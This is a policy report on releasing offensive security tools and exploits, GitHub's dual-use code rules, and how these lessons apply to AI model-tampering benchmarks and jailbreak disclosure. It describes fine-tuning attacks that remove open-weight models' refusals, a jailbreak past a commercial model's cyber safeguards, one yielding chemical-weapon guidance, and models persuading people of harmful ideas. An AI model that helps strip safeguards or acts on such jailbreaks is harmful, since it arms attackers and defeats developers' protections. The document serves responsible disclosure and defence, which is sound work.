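Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes how Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security network for health organisations, began joint legal and technical action against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike in April 2023, eleven years after the tool first appeared. Police forces followed with Operation Morpheus, a week of action from 24 to 28 June 2024 led by Britain's National Crime Agency. The agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of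 the instances, or about 86%, were offline. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) explains that addresses and domain names were flagged to the providers so that they could disable the unlicensed copies.

In March 2025, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes much of the improvement in takedown times to automated notices to hosting companies. Fortra has an interest in reporting a good result, and some criminals may have moved to other tools. But even a smaller fall would be more than anyone has achieved against criminal use of Metasploit.

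The licence therefore did little to stop criminals from getting Cobalt Strike. It did more to help Fortra pursue them afterwards, because Fortra has grounds to act against any unlicensed copy, whatever its user is doing. Because Metasploit is open, a copy of it is legitimate until someone commits a crime with it.

### What follows the release of exploit code

The Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, tested whether early release of exploit code helps defenders. Its report *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) covers almost 60,000 publicly catalogued flaws from 2017 to 2020. It uses records of how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed them and attack data from the security company Fortinet and others.

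Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code was released before a patch than when the patch came first. The exact figure means little, because the gap grows as the observation period lengthens. The previous volume put it at 47 days. Early code might push organisations to fix flaws sooner, or it might only help them notice attacks already under way, and either explanation would have been good news for defenders.

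Neither explanation fit the evidence well. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did. Detection signatures, the patterns security products use to recognise an attack, also arrived later when the exploit came first. If attacks had already been widespread but hidden, a new signature should have revealed many of them at once, but less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on the first day a signature was in use.

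Among flaws that attackers used, those with published exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much activity as the others, across six times as many organisations. The Cyentia Institute concluded that releasing exploits before patches, and perhaps releasing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

There is good evidence of a link, but weaker evidence that publication causes the extra attacks. Researchers tend to write exploits for easily exploited flaws in popular software, which attackers also prefer. Code may also come out before a patch because attackers are already using the flaw. The institute said it had ruled out all other explanations, but it had tested only the two above. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing these flaws, commissioned the work and supplied much of the data.

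The dates behind such studies are also shaky. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded date of first exploitation. For 2,401 of them, that date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the attacks began. In the first version of their data, 40% of the dates were wrong because one data collector had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. This error would make attacks seem to follow publication instantly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy caught it because their system traces every date to its source, which most earlier studies could not do.

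Many published exploits never lead to a known attack. In the Cyentia data, 6.5% of flaws had exploit code and 3.7% had recorded attacks, but only 1.3% had both. About four-fifths of the flaws with public code therefore had no recorded attacks, and about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) also finds that public exploit code and attacks are only loosely linked.

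Mosk mainly studies what happened when Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to an AI model that finds software flaws. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access, but the number that attackers exploited did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring about publishing flaws, though it covers only the first months and thirteen organisations. It is weaker evidence about exploit code, because these organisations were mostly disclosing flaws in their own products, which they could fix.

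### Turning exploits into alarms

Defenders can benefit more from public exploits than the Cyentia figures indicate. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which eventually received a published detection rule. A public exploit preceded the rule for 33 of those 37, by a median of 22 days. Because analysts were writing the rules by hand, attackers typically had the code for about three weeks before defenders had a rule.

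The team built a program called Encore to close that gap. It reads an exploit without running it and works out what traces the attack would leave in the target's records, such as a request for an unusual web address or a file that the server wouldn't normally open. It then writes rules that search for those traces. The team tested the rules on recorded attacks that used different exploit code.

Encore's rules found 43 of the 45. The rules identified the exploit itself for only 12 of them, and these stricter rules raised no false alarms in 27,081 harmless requests. The other rules flagged traffic to the vulnerable part of the site, which an analyst would still have to check. Encore also needs an exploit written in Python, and 41 of the 45 flaws affected web applications or similar systems, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of attack. Even so, Shoaib and colleagues show that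 a defender can use published attack code on the day it appears.

### Who reuses public tools

Litvak (2020) studied how attackers use offensive tools. He argued in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that the dispute over these tools had gone on for years with very little evidence. He compiled open-source attack tools in many configurations to find the patterns they leave in finished programs. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples, as Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* describes. He checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports.

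Attackers of every skill level used the tools, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. More capable criminals adapted the tools, and the most sophisticated groups built them into their own software. The most popular projects were libraries that hide code in a computer's memory and programs that control a machine remotely.

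Reuse also helped defenders. Intezer searched for one of the memory libraries and found samples of the Lazarus hacking group's tools that security products had almost entirely missed. But Litvak's map doesn't show what attackers would have done without public tools, only that they used them. He told The Daily Swig that he still lacked hard data on the benefits and doubted the value of publishing complete remote-control tools, which contain everything an intruder needs.

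### The dispute over release

Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant set off a new round of this argument in 2019. He accepted that offensive tools serve security but saw "no viable justification" for putting them on the internet without restriction. Richard Bejtlich, a security strategist at Corelight, made a similar case in *Security community tools help intruders*. He argued that public tools save intruders the cost of development, give every criminal capabilities that only a few groups once had, and make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Turla's use of Metasploit is a good example of the last problem.

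Amit Serper, a security researcher, argued the other side in an exchange that Miessler quotes in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, saying that if sophisticated groups couldn't use a public tool, they would build something that defenders had never seen. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* adds that restrictions would mostly hurt organisations too poor to buy private tools, and that popular public tools are easy to detect. Its example is Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers. Its creator released it after someone stole a copy from him at a conference in Russia, and many security products can now counter it. But IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* says that Mimikatz became a staple of government-backed break-ins almost immediately.

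Serper's point is convincing for a well-funded government group, but less so for the people at the bottom of Litvak's ranking, who copy code they don't understand and would be unlikely to write a replacement. A public tool may therefore make the best attackers slightly easier to catch while enabling attacks by people who could not have managed alone.

The commercial market offers some support for the claim about detection. Outflank (2021), a company that carries out authorised attacks, began selling its private toolset to similar teams. It advertised the toolset by saying that security products were catching both public and commercial tools, a problem that attackers presumably share.

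People who publish attack tools are unlikely to hold back voluntarily. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) collects arguments from both camps, including the point that most of these people already believe in sharing their tools. Bejtlich didn't expect to persuade them either, and instead asked them to release advice on detection and countermeasures with each new tool. This modest request would apply to most of the cases above.

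Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* argues that a successful authorised attack disproves a company's claim that its product is secure. This is the argument that applies most directly to tampering benchmarks, where a successful attack likewise disproves a claim of tamper resistance.

### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The main international law on attack tools is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in November 2001. It requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, such as breaking into a computer, intercepting its communications or damaging its data. The offence applies only if the maker, seller or distributor acts without right and intends someone to use the program for such a crime.

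The second paragraph of the article rules out liability where the purpose is not to commit one of these crimes, such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. This should protect a researcher who publishes an exploit so that companies can test their own servers, but not someone who adapts the exploit into a break-in kit and sells it for that purpose.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters rejected a ban limited to tools made only for crime, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on every tool a criminal might use. They compromised on tools made "primarily" for crime, expecting this wording to exclude most dual-use tools. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, and each country writes its own law.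 *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* mentions German and British laws against "hacking tools" as a worry for researchers, though its writers knew of no security researcher who had been prosecuted at the time.

Article 6 probably doesn't cover most model tampering. The crimes it refers to involve interfering with computers or data without the right to do so, and a person who retrains a downloaded model at home is working on their own machine. The treaty's exception for authorised testing also gives little guidance on tampering code, because people who run such code rarely need authorisation. A benchmark maintainer may still be bound by other laws or a model's licence.

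### Where the comparison with model tampering fails

*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* examines how AI researchers relied on ideas from computer security in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse and released them in stages. The comparison with computer security partly fits tampering benchmarks. Metasploit and Heretic both let people carry out difficult attacks they couldn't have written themselves. The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike suggest that restricting access to attack code may not stop it from spreading. And a developer who runs TamperBench on a model before releasing it does much the same work as a penetration tester.

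The comparison between these tools and model-tampering attacks fails on detection. An exploit has to reach someone else's computer, where it leaves traces in the logs, and Encore's rules search for those traces. A Cobalt Strike server has to communicate with the machines it controls, so investigators could find 690 instances and ask providers to disable them. Litvak could match public code to malware because defenders collect malware from the systems it attacks.

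A tampering attack on an open-weight model leaves nothing like this for defenders to find. The attacker downloads the weights, as thousands of other people do, and changes them on a private machine, so the attack code never touches a victim's network. If the altered model later helps write malware, a security product may catch the malware, but the malware won't show which model wrote it or how that model lost its refusals. Hosting sites can look for altered models only among those that people upload.

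This removes much of what defenders gained from public tools in computer security. Nobody can write a detection signature for a model on a stranger's computer, so a benchmark maintainer can't do what Bejtlich asked of toolmakers. A restrictive licence is also less useful than it was to Fortra, because if gated tampering code leaks, its owner has no servers to find and take down. Cyentia found that defenders were worst off when there was exploit code but no fix, which is the normal situation for tampering because nobody can patch the copies of a model that people already have. Among defenders, developers who have not yet released their weights have the most to gain from published tampering code.

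## The ProxyLogon exploit and GitHub's rules for dual-use code

GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, hosts Heretic and many exploits, so its rules largely determine what a maintainer can publish there. The current rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's own email software.

### The exploit and its removal

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Exchange Server, email software that organisations run on their own machines. Researchers named the flaws ProxyLogon. All four were zero-days, meaning attackers were using them before any patch existed. Microsoft's *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021) describes the attacks as limited and targeted, and attributes them to a single group, Hafnium, based in China. But Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange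 Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that at least ten government-linked or similarly advanced groups had soon used the flaws.

Microsoft released patches, and most organisations installed them quickly. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) reports nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on 1 March, with just over 100,000 still vulnerable on 9 March and about 82,000 by 12 March. The security company Palo Alto Networks (2021) separately counted 125,000 unpatched servers on 8 March and 80,000 on 11 March.

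On Wednesday 10 March, when roughly 100,000 servers were still exposed, the independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept (code that shows a flaw can be exploited) on GitHub. Jang had worked out the attack by studying Microsoft's patches, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that the code combined two of the four flaws. GitHub took the code down about six hours later.

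The code didn't work as posted, and Jang said it would crash with many errors. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) notes that most researchers deliberately leave something out of their public exploits. But three other researchers got Jang's code working after some adjustments. Breaking an exploit on purpose mainly stops attackers who can't program.

### GitHub's reasons and the critics' replies

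GitHub told Vice that it recognised the educational and research value of exploit code but had to balance this against the safety of everyone else. It had removed Jang's code because the flaw was recent and attackers were exploiting it. Jang said the removal was "ok". Jang had published the code to warn people and give them a last chance to patch.

Other researchers were angrier. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code for attacking a Microsoft product, even though a patch was out. Some accused GitHub of a double standard, since it hosted exploits for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, replied that GitHub had sometimes removed those too, and doubted that Microsoft had played any part. But The Record attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team. GitHub said it had acted on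 reports but didn't name who made them, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had treated Microsoft, its owner, like any other company.

Hutchins also made the best argument for the removal, which was that a patch protects only the servers it is installed on, and more than 50,000 were still unpatched. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that public exploit code can finally get an organisation to patch. But others told CyberScoop, in *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, that some small organisations can't patch quickly, however alarmed they are.

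The server counts give little support to Moussouris's argument. About three-quarters of the servers were already safe from new attacks before Jang posted anything, and the number still vulnerable was falling fast. By 22 March, Security Affairs (2021) reports, fewer than 30,000 remained. If Jang had waited another twelve days, the code would have had less than half as many targets.

There isn't much evidence that the code did harm, either. Ransomware gangs were exploiting the flaws by 12 March, but Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) had already described more groups exploiting them, and Vice dates a similar Microsoft warning to 8 March, two days before Jang's post. None of these accounts links a particular break-in to Jang's code.

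Copies of the exploit stayed on archive sites after GitHub removed it, and GitHub later let Jang and others upload the code again. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that defenders had lost access while attackers passed copies around on underground forums. The complaint is only half convincing, because defenders could use the archive sites too. The removal probably made the code somewhat less convenient for both sides to get for a short time.

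Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, defended publishing the exploit. He said researchers can't share their work with professionals without also sharing it with attackers, but the benefits are worth it, as they are with Metasploit. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary thought researchers could instead get much of the benefit by studying the exploit privately and publishing advice on how to defend against it.

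### Rewriting the rules

At the end of April 2021, GitHub asked the public to comment on new rules. Mike Hanley, its chief security officer, distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would not allow, from "at-rest code in support of security research", which it would welcome (Hanley (2021), in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*). An exploit stored in a repository is at rest, but it becomes part of an attack if malware on a victim's machine fetches it from GitHub and runs it.

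SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* quotes GitHub's first draft, which would have banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Jason Lang of TrustedSec objected that GitHub would have to decide what counts as harm, and that one person might apply the word to a single proof of concept and another to all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security objected that attackers' programs already downloaded Graham's code automatically, so Graham would be breaking the new rule because of what strangers did.

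GitHub changed the text and adopted it in June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* explains that the rules now explicitly permit dual-use security tools and research into exploits. GitHub also defined what it meant by harm, wrote an appeal process into the policy, and suggested a way for people to settle complaints without involving GitHub. It kept the power to restrict dual-use code in some cases, although Tenable had wanted it to give that power up.

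### The current wording

GitHub's policy, as published online in July 2026, still follows the 2021 rules. GitHub forbids using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as delivering malicious programs or running the servers that control infected machines. It defines technical harms as overuse of computing resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working) and data loss.

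To fall under the ban, content must also have had no dual-use purpose, stated or implied, "prior to the abuse occurring". This answers Graham's objection, since code published for research isn't banned just because an attacker later uses it.

GitHub may still restrict dual-use content in rare cases of "very widespread abuse", to disrupt an attack or malware campaign that is using the site to distribute an exploit or malware. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, which stops malware from fetching the file automatically but still lets researchers read it. Disabling or removing the content is a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub says they are not meant to permanently remove particular content, or copies of it, from the site. GitHub tries to contact the project's owner, who can appeal.

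GitHub also recommends two optional precautions to people who post potentially harmful research. They can identify the dangerous content in a disclaimer, either in the README or in code comments, and they can add a SECURITY.md file that explains how outsiders can contact the maintainer about abuse.

Under this wording, GitHub would have more trouble justifying the removal of Jang's exploit. In 2021 it was enough that the flaw was recent and attackers were exploiting it. Now GitHub would need to find widespread abuse of the code and a campaign distributing it through the site, and the reports from March 2021 describe neither. If GitHub did find both, it might have to remove the code rather than put it behind a login, because Jang posted it as a gist, a quick way of sharing a snippet, and GitHub gives gists as an example of content that it can't restrict that way.

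### Two cases from 2026

GitHub may still remove people who publish exploits. In spring 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published six Windows zero-days in six weeks. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft complained that recent disclosures made without warning had put its customers at unnecessary risk. GitHub removed the researcher around 23 May, and its rival GitLab did the same a few days later, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

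Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reports that attackers were already using three of the six exploits and that the reasons for GitHub's ban were unspecified. GitHub may have been responding to the code or to the researcher's lurid threats against Microsoft. The ban didn't stop the researcher from publishing another Windows exploit that November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

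In June 2026, another anonymous researcher put exploits for at least 15 products on GitHub without telling the makers, and attackers soon used at least two of the flaws. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) describes the repository as "now-removed" but doesn't identify who removed it.

The written policy therefore doesn't fully predict what GitHub will do. GitHub keeps "full discretion" over how it responds to violations, including closing an account. But unlike these releases, a tampering benchmark doesn't expose other people's computers to break-ins that are already happening.

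### How the rules apply to a tampering benchmark

On a plain reading, GitHub's ban does not cover a benchmark that includes working tampering attacks. Someone who runs one of these attacks changes a file on their own machine. No server goes down and nobody loses data, so the attack itself causes none of the technical harms in the ban. A benchmark also has an obvious research purpose from the day of its release.

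Harm that a tampered model causes later doesn't change this much. Suppose a criminal uses a benchmark's code to remove a model's safeguards, has the model write ransomware, and shuts down a hospital's computers. Downtime is a technical harm, but the benchmark supported the attack only indirectly. Investigators couldn't trace the ransomware back to the benchmark, and GitHub would see, at most, that someone had downloaded a public repository months earlier.

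The power to restrict code in cases of widespread abuse is just as unlikely to apply, because it depends on a campaign that uses GitHub to distribute the code. A person stripping models needs to download the code only once, so thousands of people could misuse a tampering tool without producing anything that looks like a campaign. The exceptions are unusual. For example, malware might take over other people's data-centre processors and fetch a benchmark from GitHub to search for attack settings on them. GitHub could act against that because of the stolen computing time, not because of the stripped models.

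Other rules are more likely to cause trouble for a benchmark. GitHub bans content that "promotes unlawful activities" or incites violence towards a person or group. Attack code is unlikely to do either, but a file of harmful training examples might contain text that does, and a README that advertised the tool for crime would risk removal. A maintainer who uploads stripped weights to a model-sharing site must also follow that site's rules.

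### Permission and justification

GitHub supports posting exploit research because it believes that this has educational value and is a net benefit to the security community. That judgement may well be right about exploit research as a whole, but it gives no information about the added risk of a particular release. GitHub's rules appear to permit both a benchmark of old, well-known attacks and a program that is the first to break a new defence.

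A host like GitHub is also badly placed to judge whether a particular attack should be released. It assumes good intentions, as a site with so many projects more or less has to, and steps in only after abuse is visible. The maintainer knows before release how well the attack works, on which models, and whether copies of those models with their safeguards removed are already public. A maintainer can cite GitHub's permission to answer a complaint that the repository breaks the rules, but that permission doesn't explain why the attack had to be public.

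A maintainer also can't count on the host to undo a mistake. Jang's code was up for about six hours, long enough for others to copy it. Requiring a login wouldn't help much either. It falls well short of gated release because anyone can open a GitHub account without explaining what they want the code for.

GitHub's two optional precautions are still worth taking, since they take almost no effort. A contact file would serve a slightly different purpose for a benchmark than for an exploit, because few abuse reports would come from victims. They would more likely come from developers whose models appear in the tests, or from readers who have found something hazardous in the training data, and a maintainer can act on both.

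The timing of a release needs its own justification. Jang had a specific group of people to warn, and each day of delay would have left fewer servers open to attack. A twelve-day delay doesn't protect a model that people have already downloaded, but it could matter a great deal if a developer is about to release a new model and can still test it against the attack.

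## Reporting attacks on commercial models

Coordinated disclosure is the security practice of telling whoever can fix a flaw before publishing it. It suits models that a company runs on its own computers much better than models that people have already downloaded. A tampering benchmark can affect both kinds, because some attacks on open weights also work through commercial fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's closed model on their own examples.

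### Report, delay, fix, publish

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. A researcher can send it one private report instead of contacting each company. The staff review the report, tell the companies whose products have the flaw, and arrange an embargo, during which the companies work on a fix and nobody publishes the flaw. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre can also give a flaw an entry in a public catalogue, which alerts firms that built the faulty product into their own.

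The time limit stops a company from hiding a flaw it would rather not fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say the traditional embargo lasts a few months. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details sooner, within 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

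### Who installs the fix

A company that runs its own model can repair it for every user at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, which was a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers). The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and users didn't have to install anything, whereas the ProxyLogon patch protected only the servers whose owners had applied it.

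Outside testers can also get a weakness fixed before anyone is exposed to it. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (FAR.AI, 2025) reports that FAR.AI's testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI dealt with the weakness before releasing the model.

None of this works for released open-weight models, which "cannot be recalled" (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025, *Illusory Safety*). The owner of a vulnerable email server wants to install the patch, but an attacker who has downloaded a model will keep it rather than switch to a safer version.

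### What happens to people who report jailbreaks

Even where a fix is possible, researchers often struggle to report the problem. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has found jailbreaks in several leading models. He and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe missing reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that never expire, and companies that grade the reports themselves.

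They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies handle jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through bounty programmes, which pay for reports but require researchers to apply first. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

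Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. In its general bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from rewards but gave an email address for reporting them and asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem. However, SpaceXAI also had an email address.

Some reporting channels exist but are hard to find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

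Confidentiality is a more serious problem for benchmark maintainers. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Such terms may prevent a researcher from warning a second company that the same attack works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is sensible until a company has fixed the flaw, but object that these agreements continue afterwards. A maintainer who submitted an attack under such an agreement could lose the right to publish the benchmark that contains it.

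The companies also grade severity themselves, often against criteria they don't publish, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate it. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are. In the Fable 5 affair, the government thought the report serious enough for export controls, while Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the severity as still contested.

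Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They cite a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's support for a bill to limit developers' liability, though OpenAI later softened that support.

### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to take four steps now:

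- narrow the confidentiality agreements, so that researchers can tell governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their work publicly after a fix or a set delay;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm;
- share jailbreak data and remedies with one another regularly.

In the medium term, they want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade every report on the same scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how long each model's fixes took.

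These proposals would help someone who finds a jailbreak and wants credit for it more than someone who maintains a benchmark. Even the narrower agreement would let researchers publish only "at a high level" and keep full prompts confidential, but a maintainer wants to publish working code. The proposals also assume that a developer can fix the model within the embargo, so they don't settle what to do about open-weight models.

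### Anthropic's cyber channel and severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports for companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the programme covers only one model and one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure rather than to any special danger from cyberattacks, and want the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

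Anthropic also published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the score seems too low for the danger, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

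The first question matters most, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. This rule is close to the idea of added risk, and Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

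A maintainer who releases an attack program could raise the attack's severity score on two of the scale's four questions, because a public technique gets the highest score for being easy to obtain and working code reduces the effort of using it. But the scale covers only cybersecurity and is meant to sort incoming reports, not to limit releases, and Anthropic still calls it an early draft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but want it to become a standard that no single company controls.

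### Google's different approach

Google helped to draft the severity scale, but it excludes jailbreaks from its own reward programme. Google (2023) excluded them because its AI products already had a dedicated channel for problems with content. It kept the exclusion when it launched a separate programme for AI flaws, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which it doesn't think a reward programme suits. SecurityWeek reports that Google wants people to use the reporting buttons inside its products instead.

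Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons. They could mark an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to explain the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. They also dispute the premise, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Google is right that blocking one jailbreak doesn't fix the underlying weakness. But engineers working on a long-term fix would presumably want to know how the jailbreak works, and users can't explain that with a button that flags a single bad answer.

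### FLARE-AI: one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI is a public, open-source tool meant to help people who find a flaw in an AI system work out whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had announced a paper in which 34 authors called for shared reporting arrangements, and the tool followed in July 2026. A user fills in six required fields, and up to 30 in total, to get a standard report that they can download or send to developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. The tool accepts reports about any AI system, and the problem doesn't have to be a conventional security flaw, so a tampering attack should qualify.

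At launch the tool was still a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. The tool's link to CERT/CC is the most useful for a maintainer whose attack affects several companies, because CERT/CC's experts review reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with firms that build on their models.

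A maintainer should check the list of recipients before sending the report. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on the report's contents, and they can include incident databases that allow public disclosure, so sending the report to one of those too early could accidentally end the embargo.

### FAR.AI's jailbreak-tuning release

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues showed in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025) that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of both commercial and open-weight models, and they released a public benchmarking toolkit. In their impact statement, they say they shared the findings with "some affected companies" before publication to give them time to add safeguards. They don't name the companies or give dates there.

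FAR.AI publicly reported early findings on 3 February 2025, more than five months before the paper, so the companies had ample public warning of the full study. Outsiders cannot tell from the impact statement whether any of them had private warning before February, when it would have helped most.

Murphy and colleagues also argued that the attack was simple enough for determined attackers to find on their own, and that defenders needed to know about it before companies offered fine-tuning for more capable models. Both points support publishing the finding, but they are weaker reasons to release a toolkit before the companies have a fix, because a toolkit also helps people who would never have worked out the attack.

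FAR.AI documented a different disclosure better, naming Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies it told about a test of whether models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Newer models from all three then attempted this far less often, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points. The companies may already have been working on this, but readers know whom FAR.AI told and can check whether those companies' models changed. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI reported that newer models, including GPT-4.1, were still vulnerable to jailbreak-tuning.

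### How much notice to give, and to whom

The operator of a fine-tuning service has the strongest claim to advance notice, because it can screen customers' training data, filter the resulting model's answers or suspend the service. The maintainer should send it a private report that proposes a publication date and gives enough detail to reproduce the attack. Forty-five days between report and publication is a reasonable starting point, because it matches the longer of Anthropic's deadlines for other companies and Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than half that time. An operator that shows real progress could be given more time, since screening training data may be harder than blocking one kind of request.

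If several services are vulnerable, the maintainer should notify all their operators on the same day. If one company makes the model and another hosts the fine-tuning, both need to be told. The maintainer should avoid any agreement that lets a company postpone publication indefinitely. If an operator doesn't answer, CERT/CC can try to reach it, but the deadline should stay the same.

Researchers can release the rest of the benchmark without waiting. TamperBench has already dropped the step of hiding harmful training examples. That step matters only against a service that checks customers' data, so other benchmarks for open-weight models can leave it out too.

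A defence's author usually has no users to protect, so the main reason to give them notice is to get the science right. Two weeks with the code and results should be enough for them to spot a wrong setting or a faulty reimplementation. Such errors are a practical concern because Hossain and colleagues had trouble reproducing some published defences exactly. The author shouldn't get a veto, but the maintainer should ask whether anyone is using the defence in a product or an upcoming model. If so, the developer of that product or model needs notice too.

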